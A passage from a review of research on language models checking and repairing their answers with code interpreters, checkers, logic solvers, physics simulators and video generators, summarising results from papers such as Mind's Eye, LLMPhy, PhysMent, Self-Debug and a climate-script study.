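Without the special training, the same procedure lowered scores. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, fell from 44.7% to 34.1% on DMC and from 58.6% to 38.5% on LCB-IO. The original CWM lost 4.8 and 7.4 points. The researchers read through examples and saw models predicting outputs badly and ignoring the feedback. The models were correcting themselves with no outside signal, and would have scored higher by submitting their first attempts. A capable reasoning model isn't necessarily a good judge of its own work, although the trained version of CWM shows that training can help.

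Real tests also catch errors that a model should have been able to avoid. Contest problems usually include one to four example tests, with inputs and expected outputs, in the question itself. Qwen3-32B's programs passed all of these tests only 56.3% of the time on DMC and 72.3% on LCB-IO. With ten attempts per problem, at least one program passed them on 79.0% of DMC problems and 88.8% of LCB-IO problems, so the model could often have found a better candidate.

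However, the improvement on the printed tests was larger than the real improvement, as measured by the hidden tests. When the trained CWM used its own predictions to revise its programs on DMC, 17.0% of them went from failing the printed tests to passing them, but only 10.4% went from failing the hidden tests to passing them. Another 5.0% went from passing the hidden tests to failing them.

### When someone has to write the check

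Most questions don't come with tests, so someone has to turn the wording into a check. Balunović and colleagues chose problems for which this is much easier than finding the answer. One asks for 32 pairs of positive whole numbers, with x smaller than y, for which

∛(7x² − 13xy + 7y²) = y − x + 1

The pair (7, 13) works because the left side is the cube root of 343, which is 7, and the right side is 13 − 7 + 1 = 7. A line of code can check a pair, though finding 32 of them takes some insight.

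Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found a few correct pairs, guessed a pattern and extended it to (5014, 5314). For that pair, the left side is the cube root of 27,274,396, or about 301.013, and the right side is 301. The checker rejected the pair because the cube root isn't a whole number. A checker with the 1% tolerance that Tang and colleagues used for probabilities would have accepted it.

The team wrote a checker like this for every problem and, in one experiment, gave its messages to o3-mini. Accuracy rose from 60.54% to 66.94%, which means o3-mini solved about one in six of the problems it would otherwise have failed. That is a surprisingly small gain from a nearly perfect check. Messages about badly formatted answers had already added about 15 points, which are included in the 60.54%. A formatting error is easy to fix once it is pointed out, but a message that a matrix has the wrong rank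 doesn't show the model how to build a better one.

Accuracy alone understates the checker's value, though, because a user who has one also knows which third of the problems remain unsolved, instead of having wrong answers mixed in with the right ones.

The 66.94% figure also depends on an expert having written the checker. Balunović and colleagues report that models couldn't write correct checkers, but they base this on initial trials and give no figures. The models were from early 2025 or before, so this is weak evidence about current models. Writing checkers isn't easy for people either. The team tested its checkers on known solutions and had a second person review every problem, but still had to correct five checkers and drop five problems after publication.

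### Testing a translation on small examples

If a model has to write the check, it can at least test its translation on cases simple enough to judge directly. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) does this for logic puzzles, including some from the American law school admissions test. In one puzzle, six technicians repair radios, televisions and video recorders, and one condition is that Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs.

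A model translates each condition into the language of Z3, a constraint solver. It might mistakenly write "there is a type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair" instead of "for every type of machine, Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair it". The two versions differ by a single word in the code, and both run without an error.

The method, *semantic self-verification*, has the model produce two small examples for each condition:

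- One that the condition allows: Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions. Z3 should find this possible.
- One that it forbids: Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions. Z3 should find this impossible.

The faulty translation fails on the second example. It allows Stacy and Yolanda to both repair televisions as long as they don't both repair radios, so Z3 finds the forbidden case possible. The system then asks the model to fix the translation, or samples a new one. It marks the answer as verified if every condition passes both of its examples and the program meets a few requirements on its form.

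With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on 230 law-school questions to 71.3%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-4 reasoning in words and 43.0% for an earlier method that also used a solver. Raza and Milic-Frayling's system scored 55.7% without repair or repeated sampling, so testing translations and trying again added about 16 points beyond the gain from using a solver. Separating these two gains is useful because many experiments with code compare a model that both calculates and checks with a model that does neither.

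Across all five collections of puzzles, roughly 1,000 answers were marked as verified, and none was wrong once errors in the datasets were corrected. About 50 of these answers were to the law-school questions. Three of those disagreed with the dataset, but the researchers confirmed from the original test's answer key that the dataset was wrong.

The system answered 71.3% of the law-school questions correctly but could verify only 21.7%, so the check rejected about 70% of its correct answers, usually because the translation was faulty. In a sample of failures, the program was wrong in 53% of cases, the example in 10%, both in 23%, and the program was badly formed in the rest. A failed check is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, although a pass is strong evidence that it is right. On easier puzzles the system could verify up to 75% of answers.

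With the weaker GPT-3.5, nothing passed on the two hardest collections, and five wrong answers passed on the others. Two of these passed because the examples didn't cover the fault. In one, the translation treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example described someone who was nice but not kind. Two more had conditions that weren't in the question. In the fifth, the model made the same error in both the program and the example, translating "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet".

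### When the solver does worse than the text

Raza and Milic-Frayling's results make solvers look like an easy improvement. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, compared five newer models on four sets of reasoning questions, and the solver usually made things worse. Each model answered once in words and once by writing a program for Z3. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the solver won 4, tied 1 and lost 15. Two of the sets show how far the results diverge (all figures are percentages correct):

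| Model | ProofWriter, text | ProofWriter, solver | FOLIO, text | FOLIO, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 40.6 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 49.0 | 66.6 | 90.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 93.3 | 59.6 |
| o3-mini | 88.9 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2 | 49.4 | 92.5 | 52.0 |

ProofWriter states all its facts and rules in simple sentences, so they need little translation into formal notation, and a weak reasoner gains a lot from a solver. FOLIO uses more natural English and draws on knowledge of the world. Putting its problems into formal notation caused o3-mini's 44.5-point loss. The abstract describes this as a loss on "factual" tasks, although FOLIO is a collection of logic problems.

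Even a short sentence can be ambiguous. Ganguly and colleagues show several translations that a model produced for "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed." "Works hard" could apply to both subjects or only to physics, and under the second reading people who study math will succeed even if they don't work hard. A person would probably settle on the first reading without noticing the second, but a formal translation must specify one.

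These figures also show that the solver has limited value as a check. On FOLIO, o3-mini was right on 94.5% of questions when it reasoned in words and on only 50.0% with the solver. So on at least 44.5% of questions, the text answer was right and the solver's wasn't. A solver check would therefore fail to confirm at least 47% of the right text answers, and a loop that revised answers to match the solver would make many of them wrong. In Raza and Milic-Frayling's experiments, GPT-4 was right on only 70.6% of FOLIO questions when it reasoned in words, and their solver method raised that to 80.9%. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but translation plausibly becomes the main source of error once a model reasons well in words.

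Ganguly and colleagues tested whether measures based on the probabilities DeepSeek-V3 gave to its own words could predict which translations were wrong. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong translation as more uncertain than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Most scores were between 0.5 and 0.65. Variation in the program's structure between samples was sometimes a better predictor, scoring 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter. However, that test used 100 questions, and o3-mini gets about 94% of ProofWriter right with the solver, so there can have been only a handful of errors to detect.

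### Right answers with weaker arguments

All these experiments score the final answer. In mathematics the argument often matters as much, and using code can weaken it, a problem Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call *tool-induced myopia*. For example, a model asked for the smallest value of an expression may use Python to try many inputs and report the lowest result. That number may well be right, but the search doesn't prove that no lower value exists.

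To measure the effect, the researchers took problems that a model had answered correctly and had GPT-5 compare the solution written with code to the one without. GPT-5 chose the solution without code more often for five of the seven models. The exceptions were o4-mini, where the split was nearly even, and Claude Opus 4, where GPT-5 chose the solution with code 58.6% of the time. These two models had also gained the most accuracy from code, which doesn't fit the simple view that heavier tool use means worse reasoning.

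The average effect was small. GPT-5 preferred the solutions without code 52.4% of the time, and solutions with code left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without. With code, arithmetic mistakes became rarer, while gaps in logic and unsupported assumptions became more common. The researchers also read 70 solutions and found the problem in 54% of them, but they had picked the ones that looked worst on their other measures, so this isn't an estimate of how common the problem is.

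Trying cases by computer is often a sensible way to start. Balunović and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve small versions of a problem by brute force and then generalise, and it solved 18% of their problems, compared with 5% without code. But in that experiment a checker tested the final object, so a wrong guess at the pattern couldn't pass. When the task is to write a proof, the search may be the only support for the answer.

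Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried to make GPT-4.1 use code more carefully by adding a sentence to the prompt that told it to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the new solutions better than the ordinary ones with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% GPT-4.1 scored without code. The researchers also trained the model further on pairs of better and worse solutions. GPT-5 rated the retrained model's solutions better 58.2% of the time, and accuracy was 27.6%, slightly above the original 27.0%.

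## Experiments with physics engines and scientific simulators

Interpreters and solvers work out the consequences of whatever a language model writes down. A physics engine also contains the laws of motion, so it can correct a model that gets the physics wrong. Such errors were common in 2022. For example, GPT-3 answered that the heavier of two baseballs dropped from the same height would land first.

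### Simulating before the model answers

That year Liu and colleagues built Mind's Eye, which puts a simulation's result in the prompt before the model answers. A small language model writes the scene file for MuJoCo, for example by turning "greater mass" into masses of 10 and 1. An ordinary program then reduces the outcome to a one-sentence hint for the larger model that answers the question. The hint might be that both balls have the same acceleration.

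The researchers tested this on 39 kinds of question about motion, friction, free fall, projectiles, collisions and slopes, with 100 questions of each kind. The table gives the percentage that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt (*zero-shot*) and with five (*few-shot*).

| What GPT-3 received | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 24.0 | 38.2 |
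| A correct hint | 51.9 | 84.2 |
| A hint about the wrong quantity | 30.4 | 54.3 |
| A hint with the wrong result | 24.6 | 39.6 |

For one model, correct hints added 27.9 points zero-shot and 46.0 few-shot. The average gains across six models of different sizes were lower, at 18.4 and 34.2 points, because smaller models made less use of the hints.

Liu and colleagues warn that a poor simulator could make a model perform worse than it would with none. In their test, average accuracy with wrong simulation results was about the same as without a hint, though some of the wrong results may have caused GPT-3 to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

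The gains also came under favourable conditions. MuJoCo produced both the hints and the reference answers, so a correct hint often contained the answer or was one step away from it. The researchers had trained the translating model on 200,000 examples built from templates for the same 39 kinds of question, which made translation much easier than it would be for an unfamiliar question.

Mind's Eye gives the model a hint from a simulation before it answers, but doesn't check the answer afterwards. In one error that Liu and colleagues show, the hint is that X is faster after a collision, but the model answers that Y is. Comparing the answer with the simulation would have caught this. In another, the model is asked which of two objects falling from different heights lands first. The hint is only that their accelerations are equal, which is true but doesn't determine which lands first.

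### Revising until the simulation matches

*LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that does compare and revise. In the main test, a pusher hits a tray holding wine glasses, martini glasses and bottles, and the system must predict which objects stay upright. That depends on the friction, stiffness, damping and inertia of each type of object, which a picture doesn't show. The system therefore also receives a recording of the same types of object, arranged differently, on a tray hit at a different speed.

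The loop works as follows:

1. The language model writes a program containing its guesses for the hidden values.
2. MuJoCo runs the program and recreates the recorded collision.
3. The system measures how far the simulated objects' paths are from the recorded ones.
4. The model receives its earlier programs with their errors and guesses again.

This repeats until the error is small enough or 30 rounds have passed, and the system keeps the best guess. It uses a similar loop of up to five rounds to work out, from images, where each object stands on the new tray. A final simulation then predicts which objects fall.

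The best version got 66.3% of these predictions right. Six people who watched the videos got 54.2%, and a version that found the hidden values with CMA-ES, a standard search method with no knowledge of physics, got 59.7%. However, the best version also used a better model to read the images than the CMA-ES version did. When both used GPT-4o for that, the language model scored 62.0%, and its lead over CMA-ES was within the margin of error.

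To test the search for hidden values separately, Cherian and colleagues supplied the true positions of the objects:

| How the system chose the hidden values | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One random guess | 50.8 |
| Best of 30 random guesses | 72.0 |
| CMA-ES | 75.8 |
| Language model with feedback | 77.3 to 79.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a simulation to choose between guesses. Letting a language model revise its guesses, instead of drawing them at random, added another 5 to 8 points but needed far more computing than the standard methods. In the loop that reads the images, GPT-4o got an object's colour, type and position all correct 36.8% of the time after one round and 56.0% after five.

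A close match doesn't prove that the hidden values are right, because different combinations of values can produce the same motion. The researchers also had a robot push a tray of real boxes that weighed about 18 grams each. Two language models estimated the weight at 8.7 and 12.0 grams, CMA-ES at 0.76 and another standard method at 49.1. Yet all four sets of estimates reproduced the original recording about equally well. As with Codex's program for the twins puzzle, changing the conditions revealed more than a single match did. When the researchers used the same values to predict pushes at other speeds, the language models' predictions were more accurate.

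The simulated trays were also easier than a real problem in one respect, because MuJoCo had generated the recordings and some set of values would therefore reproduce them exactly. If a simulator's equations are wrong for the real system, there may be no such set.

### Models that have to design the experiment

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose what to simulate and what to compare, which the researchers had decided in LLMPhy. The benchmark has 105 MuJoCo scenes and 26 tools for pushing, moving and measuring objects or letting time pass. One task is to find which of several spheres is hollow by watching them roll. The model is told how many rounds it has, can use several tools in each, and fails if it runs out of rounds before answering.

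The table gives the percentage of scenes that each of seven models got right:

| Model | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4 | 37.1 | 46.7 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| GLM-5 | 46.7 | 37.7 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 42.3 | 40.5 |
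| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 27.6 |

Much of the range in scores, from 25% to 67%, comes from the number of rounds. Averaged over the four round limits, the models scored between 28.6% and 50.0%. Gemini and Kimi improved greatly with more rounds, while GPT-5.5 and Claude did not improve. Chan and colleagues suggest that extra rounds led the stronger models to second-guess themselves, but GPT-5.5's largest drop is about three scenes, which could easily be chance.

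At least 99.9% of the models' tool calls were valid, but the models struggled to plan experiments in which each step depends on the result of the last, such as gradually tilting a ramp until a block slides. On the standard scenes that needed this kind of procedure but only one physical concept, GPT-5.5 scored 36.7% and no other model scored above 25%.

In some of the recorded runs, models made poor use of a working simulator. DeepSeek R1 had to find a block's friction from the angle at which it starts to slide. It calculated an angle from the block's starting position and answered after two of its five rounds, without tilting the ramp. Qwen had to measure how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. It simulated a tenth of a second, saw no movement and used the textbook formula instead, which gave an acceptable answer.

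Other runs went wrong because the model relied too heavily on the simulator. One question gave the mass of a disk as 2 kg, but the simulated disk had a mass of 3.14 kg. GPT-5.5 used the simulator's figure and got the energy wrong. In another case, the scene file had the wrong friction values, so when Kimi pushed two equally heavy blocks with the same force, the one that was supposed to have high friction slid 40 times as far as the other. Kimi wrote that this result made no physical sense but still gave it as its answer.

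Some of the failures came from errors in the benchmark. For a question about which rope had the higher tension, the answer key listed the number of the weight hanging from the rope, so a model that correctly named the rope was marked wrong. The researchers also found 150 answers, across 33 scenes, that the automatic marking had rejected because of wording, rounding or format. The scores therefore understate how much physics the models got right. However, the recorded runs still show that a model can use a good physics engine's commands correctly and yet run an experiment that doesn't test its answer.

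### Choosing which claims to check

Long answers also raise the problem of which parts to check. In one question, Xu and colleagues asked SimulRAG how much warmer the city of Syktyvkar will be in 2040 than in 2006 under a certain emissions scenario, and whether the change is negligible, modest or significant.

SimulRAG checks a claim only if it has weak support among the model's sampled answers and another model classifies it as testable with the simulator. The second condition ruled out about 35% of climate claims, 41% of influenza claims and 50% of city traffic claims.

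The simulator runs once per question, and a language model compares each selected claim with the result. Skipping a claim therefore avoids a call to the language model but doesn't reduce the amount of simulation.

Xu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which 45% of claims to check. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that the system accepts. Averaged over the three subjects and two language models, choosing at random scored 73.6 out of 100, choosing uncertain claims scored 76.6, and choosing claims that were both uncertain and testable in the simulator scored 81.4. Considering testability therefore improved the score more than considering uncertainty did. Checking all the claims would have added only about 2 points.

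SimulRAG's final answers contained 30.4% more true claims than those of the best simpler method that used the same simulators, and the proportion of claims that were true was 16.3% higher. But the reference answers also came from the simulators, so for many claims "true" means agreeing with the simulator. For example, nobody could work out from general knowledge that the emulator gives 0.29°C for Syktyvkar. The results show that SimulRAG conveys a simulator's output well, but not whether the forecasts are right.

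Checking can also introduce errors. In a review of about 21,000 claims, the researchers found about 165 explicit errors. In about 70% of them, the system had the relevant simulation output but the model misinterpreted it when rewriting the claim. Another 5% came from failures to turn a vague question into precise settings. The system rejects settings that are badly formatted, use unknown names or have values outside the permitted range, which it did 30 times in 600 calls, but it would accept a wrong value within that range.

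### Simulators that learned from data

MuJoCo calculates how objects move from their masses, the forces on them and the laws of motion. If a result looks wrong, someone can inspect those numbers and equations. SimulRAG's climate and influenza tools are instead *emulators*, neural networks trained to imitate slower scientific simulators. An emulator can produce a result in a fraction of the time, but it only approximates the original simulator and may be unreliable for conditions unlike those in its training data.

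A video generator is even less like a physics engine. It learns from footage how to continue a picture plausibly. It needs no list of masses and forces, so it can handle a photograph that would be very hard to turn into a MuJoCo scene. But nothing in it enforces the laws of motion, so a ball may pass through a wall in a video that otherwise looks real. The same picture can also produce different videos.

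A model that uses a video generator as a simulator has to decide when to request a video and whether to rely on it. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Meet Language Models*, trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do both. The model receives one image and a multiple-choice question about what happens next in a puzzle, such as a maze, or in a real scene. It can answer directly or write a request to Helios, a video generator. If it requests a video, it accepts the result, rejects it or marks it as uncertain, and decides how much weight to give it. It can make up to three attempts.

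The model first learned to produce these steps from examples. In the main stage of training, another model scored its decisions, with access to the correct answer and a video of what really happened. A right answer earned 1 point. The penalties were 0.05 for each simulation, 0.25 for rejecting a useful video and 0.5 for accepting a misleading one. The trained model has no access to the real outcome when it answers new questions.

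The first two columns of figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Puzzles | Real scenes | Share of questions simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 72.3 | 70.4 | 42.5% |
| Simulates every time | 68.6 | 67.2 | 100% |
| Doesn't judge the videos | 65.3 | 64.8 | 42.5% |
| Trained on examples only | 61.8 | 59.6 | 23.0% |
| Untrained, no simulator | 33.2 | 39.8 | 0% |

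The fully trained model requested a video for 45.8% of puzzles and 38.4% of real scenes. It was more accurate than the version that always simulated and used less than half as many simulations. Learning to judge the videos mattered even more, since accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points without it.

Access to Helios barely changed the scores of untrained models. Gemini 3 Flash gained little more than a point on each test, and the untrained Qwen model lost about a point on each. This supports the impression from PhysMent that a model needs skill as well as access. However, training accounts for most of the improvement in the table, and the fully trained model was not tested without videos, so it is unclear how much the videos contribute.

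Zhou and colleagues also tested the model's judgment on videos of known quality. It accepted 92.3% of the good videos and only 9.0% of the badly corrupted ones. But it was often too strict. Depending on the type of flaw, it rejected 78% to 92% of the flawed videos that the scoring model rated as still useful. That fits the training, which penalized accepting a misleading video twice as heavily as rejecting a useful one.

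### Using the simulator before deployment

In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used the simulator to train models rather than to help them while answering. They had first tried giving it to models as a tool, but the models often couldn't write simulation code that ran and described the physics correctly. In a later test, an AI agent succeeded on one of three problems when it wrote MuJoCo files directly, and on all three, with minor corrections, when it could assemble scenes from the researchers' ready-made parts, such as a mass hanging from a pulley.

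For training, a program connects the same parts at random, simulates the result in MuJoCo, and turns the recording into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The language model answers without a simulator and is rewarded if its answer is within 5% of MuJoCo's value. Most of the models were trained on about 6,400 questions.

The researchers then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. None of the training questions came from real exams.

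| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 | 40.0 |

The gains are between 4.3 and 7.5 points, a little less than the 5 to 10 in the paper's abstract. With only 77 problems, a gain of 4.4 points means solving about three more, so the gain in any single row could be luck. But all five models improved, both on these problems and on 512 textbook problems. Part of the smallest model's gain probably has little to do with physics, since training it on mathematics problems raised its olympiad score from 5.7% to 10.0%, more than half the gain from the simulated problems.

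Filtering out questions that a model could answer correctly while ignoring how objects interact raised the smallest model's score on the olympiad problems from 7.1% to 13.2%. For example, a question about a block sliding on a movable wedge might have the same answer even if the block were glued to the wedge. To find such questions, the researchers removed parts of each scene or fixed them together, ran the simulation again and discarded any question whose answer stayed the same. This eliminated about 15% of the questions.

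How the model learned from the simulator also mattered. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 200,000 solutions written by stronger models, its olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. Rewarding it for its own correct answers raised the score to 25.2%.

Training of this kind can help with problems that the simulator doesn't cover. For example, the researchers' set of parts couldn't represent a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star. Qwen2.5-32B failed this problem in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards. The trained model also needs no simulator time when it answers. But this leaves the user with no simulation result to check an answer against, and the model still gets most of the olympiad problems wrong.

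## Experiments on repeated repair and its cost

When an answer fails its check, the system can either generate a new one (resampling) or revise the failed one, as a human programmer would (repair). A second attempt may succeed even without feedback, so the fair test of repair is whether it succeeds more often than resampling with the same amount of compute.

Early work on repair didn't always make that comparison. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, explain in words what it did, and revise it using the explanation and any test results. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on tasks that came with tests, and by 2–3% on database queries that had none. Self-Debug could also match models that generated more than ten times as many candidate programs, which made feedback look efficient.

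### Repair against fresh attempts

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing drafts with writing more independent drafts, keeping the total number of drafts and repairs equal. On 300 programming challenges, GPT-4's success rate with ten drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 independent drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 independent drafts. Olausson and colleagues think a wider range of drafts is more likely to include one close enough to correct for a single repair to fix.

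They found it hard to predict when repairing a draft would work better than writing a new one. A model repairs its mistakes more often on easy tasks, but a new draft is also more likely to be right on those tasks.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested the components of repair separately. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small code model, had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

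| What the model received on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Also its failed program, marked as wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Also the failing input, expected output and actual output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Also a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The test output in the third row made no detectable difference compared with the placebo in the second row. Including the failed program in the prompt made the two smaller models do worse. Verma attributes this to *anchoring*, the tendency of a model that sees its old program to write it again. When the prompt included the previous attempt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt left it out. Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, so prompt length is probably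 not the cause.

Whether repair appears to help depends on what it is compared with. The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when it repaired its code using test output than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with resampling.

Anchoring did less harm to models whose first attempts were better. Across two families of models, the placebo lowered scores by 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of the tasks, but by only 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. This leaves open whether repair is the better choice for stronger models.

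Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reports that repair solves more tasks than resampling. Four models were tested on the 164 HumanEval tasks, with either five attempts per task guided by error messages or five independent samples. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with resampling, and Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% and 86.0%. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% with both methods, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with resampling. The differences amount to only a few tasks, and the two methods also used different temperature settings.

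Arimbur also reports that repair used about half as many tokens as resampling for the 70B model, 112,000 against 231,000. (A *token* is a word or part of a word, and providers charge for text by the token.) The saving seems to come from stopping early, which resampling can also do. The repair runs stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling figure covers five programs for every task, at about 280 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass, it would have needed at most about 78,000 tokens, assuming its first programs passed as often as the first attempts in the repair runs.

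The newer comparisons largely support Olausson and colleagues' findings. Weak models do better with fresh attempts than with repair, while stronger models do about equally well with either. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may make better use of feedback.

### How much to tell the model

In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) tested whether more detailed feedback improves repair, using 165 competition problems. Llama 3.1 70B could write three programs for each problem and submit one.

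| Feedback after a failed attempt | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (three independent programs) | 27.3 |
| Pass or fail only | 28.8 |
| Failed tests, with expected and actual outputs | 29.5 |
| Failed and passed tests | 29.5 |
| Values of variables from a debugger | 26.5 |

The best and worst results differ by only about five problems. For the 8B version of the model, every kind of feedback did slightly worse than generating three independent programs.

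The researchers suggest that the models had usually misunderstood how to solve the problem. An error message helps with a mistake in carrying out a plan, but if the plan itself is wrong, the message only shows that the program fails. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but another of their results fits it. GPT-4o solved 27.6% of problems with three independent programs and 23.1% with ordinary repair. With repair, the figure rose to 31.5% when the prompt also told the model to reason about the problem after a failure. Some of that gain comes from reasoning alone, since a reasoning prompt also raised the figure for independent programs to 29.0%.

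Detailed feedback also made successive programs more alike, as it had in Verma's experiment. With a limit of 100 programs and ten submissions, Llama 3.1 70B performed best with many separate chains of at most three attempts each.

Feedback can be much more useful when it comes from someone who understands the mistake. Olausson and colleagues found that 52.6% of repairs to GPT-4's programs passed when human programmers explained what was wrong, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 wrote its own explanations.

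A loop can also give the model feedback and have it write a new answer instead of editing the old one. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes a checking system that chooses between a Python interpreter, a logic solver and a search engine. When the system judged one of GPT-4o's answers incorrect, GPT-4o used the feedback either to write a new solution or to edit the old one. The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly on sets covering mathematics, logic and general knowledge.

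| Feedback | Method | Mathematics | Logic | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | – | 69.4 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| "Incorrect" only | Fresh | 69.7 | 76.0 | 84.3 |
| "Incorrect" only | Edit | 71.7 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Reason for the error | Fresh | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| Reason for the error | Edit | 72.3 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Reason and suggested fix | Fresh | 73.4 | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Reason and suggested fix | Edit | 72.6 | 74.3 | 83.8 |

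On all three sets, writing a fresh solution worked better than editing the previous one when the feedback included a reason, but worse when it gave only a verdict. The sets contain only 229 to 350 questions each, so most of the gaps are ten questions or fewer.

On logic problems, editing with a reason made GPT-4o less accurate than it was on its first try. This can happen only if the checker rejected some right answers and GPT-4o then changed them to wrong ones.

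The suggested fix can also contain the answer. One question asks for the smallest n such that exactly half of the fractions 1/1, 1/2, ..., 1/n have a finite decimal expansion. GPT-4o counted six such fractions, treated six as half of ten, and answered 10. The Python check found 12, and the suggested fix included that number. A second attempt that gets such a question right may have copied the checker's result, so it is not independent evidence that the result is correct.

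### When repair removes the only warning

These experiments scored answers against tests or known solutions. Many scientific scripts have neither, so a crash is the only automatic sign of trouble. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung) studied the effect of repair on such scripts.

The seven tasks involved analysing output from E3SM, a large climate model, and comparing some of it with observations. The simplest task summarised river-flow measurements in three steps, while the hardest took 23 steps and compared rainfall, evaporation and runoff in six river basins with several sets of observations. Six language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4) attempted each task four times, making 168 runs in total.

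In one condition, the prompt gave the file locations, variable names and grid structure, and the models wrote Python freely. If a script crashed, the model received the error message and could revise the script up to three times. Scripts that finished went straight to grading.

In the other condition, the models used ESFlow, a system the researchers built around 24 expert-validated analysis tools. The model reads a catalogue of the tools and writes a short workflow that specifies which to run, in what order and with what settings. ESFlow checks the workflow against the catalogue and then runs it. Crashes triggered the same repair loop.

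A run counted as a success only if its final numbers exactly matched those from a workflow that the researchers had built by hand and inspected. A failure counted as obvious if any specialist would immediately reject the result, such as equal rainfall in the Amazon and Orange basins.

| Outcome (168 runs each) | Free code, before repair | Free code, after repair | ESFlow, before repair | ESFlow, after repair |
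|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obvious failure | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

Free code succeeded in about 5% of runs before repair and 9% afterwards, while silent failures rose from 16% to 39%. Repair got rid of 61 crashes, but only 6 of those runs became successes and 39 became silent failures. Of the believable results, 9 of 36 were right before repair and 15 of 81 afterwards.

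The content of the error messages explains this pattern. When a script crashes because a file is missing or two arrays have different shapes, the model can use the message to fix the problem. But the message doesn't show whether the script averages correctly, and once the script runs to the end, there are no more messages. The number of failures that the researchers traced mainly to a wrong algorithm or combination of steps rose from 5 to 34. Some of those faults were probably in the original scripts but hidden by the crashes, while the repairs may have introduced others.

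Using stronger models did not prevent silent failures. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 26 of the 39 new ones. Comparing the models' answers would not have caught every failure, because different models often made the same choice. In the simplest task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the extremes.

The grading was strict, however, and it favoured ESFlow. A free script had to reproduce every number exactly, including the effects of choices on which specialists might differ, such as how to transfer data from one grid to another. In one of GPT-5's silent failures, the script did not account for coastal grid cells being partly ocean, and its basin averages were within 1–2% of the reference. That is a mistake, but it might not change a conclusion. The models also had to write each script in one go, without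 first opening the data files as a coding agent normally would. The 5% therefore probably understates how often free code is useful, but these test conditions less easily explain the direction in which repair moved the results.

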